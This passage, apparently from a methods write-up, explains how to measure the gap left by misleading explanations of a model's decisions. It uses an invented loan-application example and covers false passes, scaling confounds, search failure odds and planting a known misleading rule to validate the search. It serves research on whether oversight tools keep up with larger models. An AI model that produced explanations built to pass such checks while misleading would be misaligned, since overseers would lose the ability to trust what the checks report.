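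With so many lists to check, some are likely to pass by luck. A list that agrees with the model on 89 per cent of all applications should fail, but it has about a 0.07 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent on a sample of 10,000. Among a million such lists, around 700 would pass. The experimenters should therefore test the worst lists again on fresh applications before they report a gap.

Researchers could also repeat the measurement with several pass marks in case the trend depends on the one chosen, much as fairwashing researchers measured fidelity at different levels of apparent unfairness. Reporting simulatability gain as well would let them compare their results with those of earlier studies on self-explanations.

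### When something else grows with the model

Larger models often come with stronger AI readers, longer explanations and bigger research budgets. The next table continues the invented example and shows the gap the search finds, in percentage points.

| What changes with model size | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| The reader also gets stronger | 31 | 23 | 14 |
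| Explanations also get longer | 31 | 38 | 45 |
| The search also tries more candidates | 31 | 36 | 40 |

The same models could produce all four rows. The stronger reader applies a stricter test, and the longer lists widen the choice of explanations. The more thorough search finds worse lists that a less thorough search would miss. If the experimenters changed two of these at once, the effects could cancel and make the curve look flat.

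The first row shows whether size alone matters. The second would be more useful to someone deciding whether oversight will keep up with better models, since that person expects to have better tools for them. An increase in the fourth row shows that the fixed search was missing a lot. We can't conclude anything about the models from that increase, because the first row shows that a fixed search finds about the same gap at every size.

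### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the search finds no misleading list for the large model. This doesn't show that the gap is small. If a share $p$ of the candidates would both pass and mislead badly, then $n$ random tries find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a million tries, the chance of finding a misleading explanation is 63 per cent if one candidate in a million misleads, and 1 per cent if only one in 100 million does. But $G$ can be the same in both cases. If a search fails, the experimenters learn that misleading explanations are rare or hard for that method to reach.

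This matters most for circuits. A million tries would cover every circuit in the XOR network with 18 connections, but only about one in a million of the circuits in a network with 40. The same number of tries would therefore search the larger network much less thoroughly, so the measured gap could shrink with size even if $G$ was growing.

The experimenters can check the search by planting a misleading explanation for it to find. At every model size, they choose the ordinary applications so that low incomes match the rejected postcodes in 95 per cent of cases. An income rule should then pass the test and fail on the new cases, which they can confirm directly for each model. If the search finds the income rule in the small models but misses it in the large ones, a falling gap is probably caused by the search. Finding the planted rule every time is only a minimum requirement, since a misleading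 explanation that nobody planted may be much harder to find.
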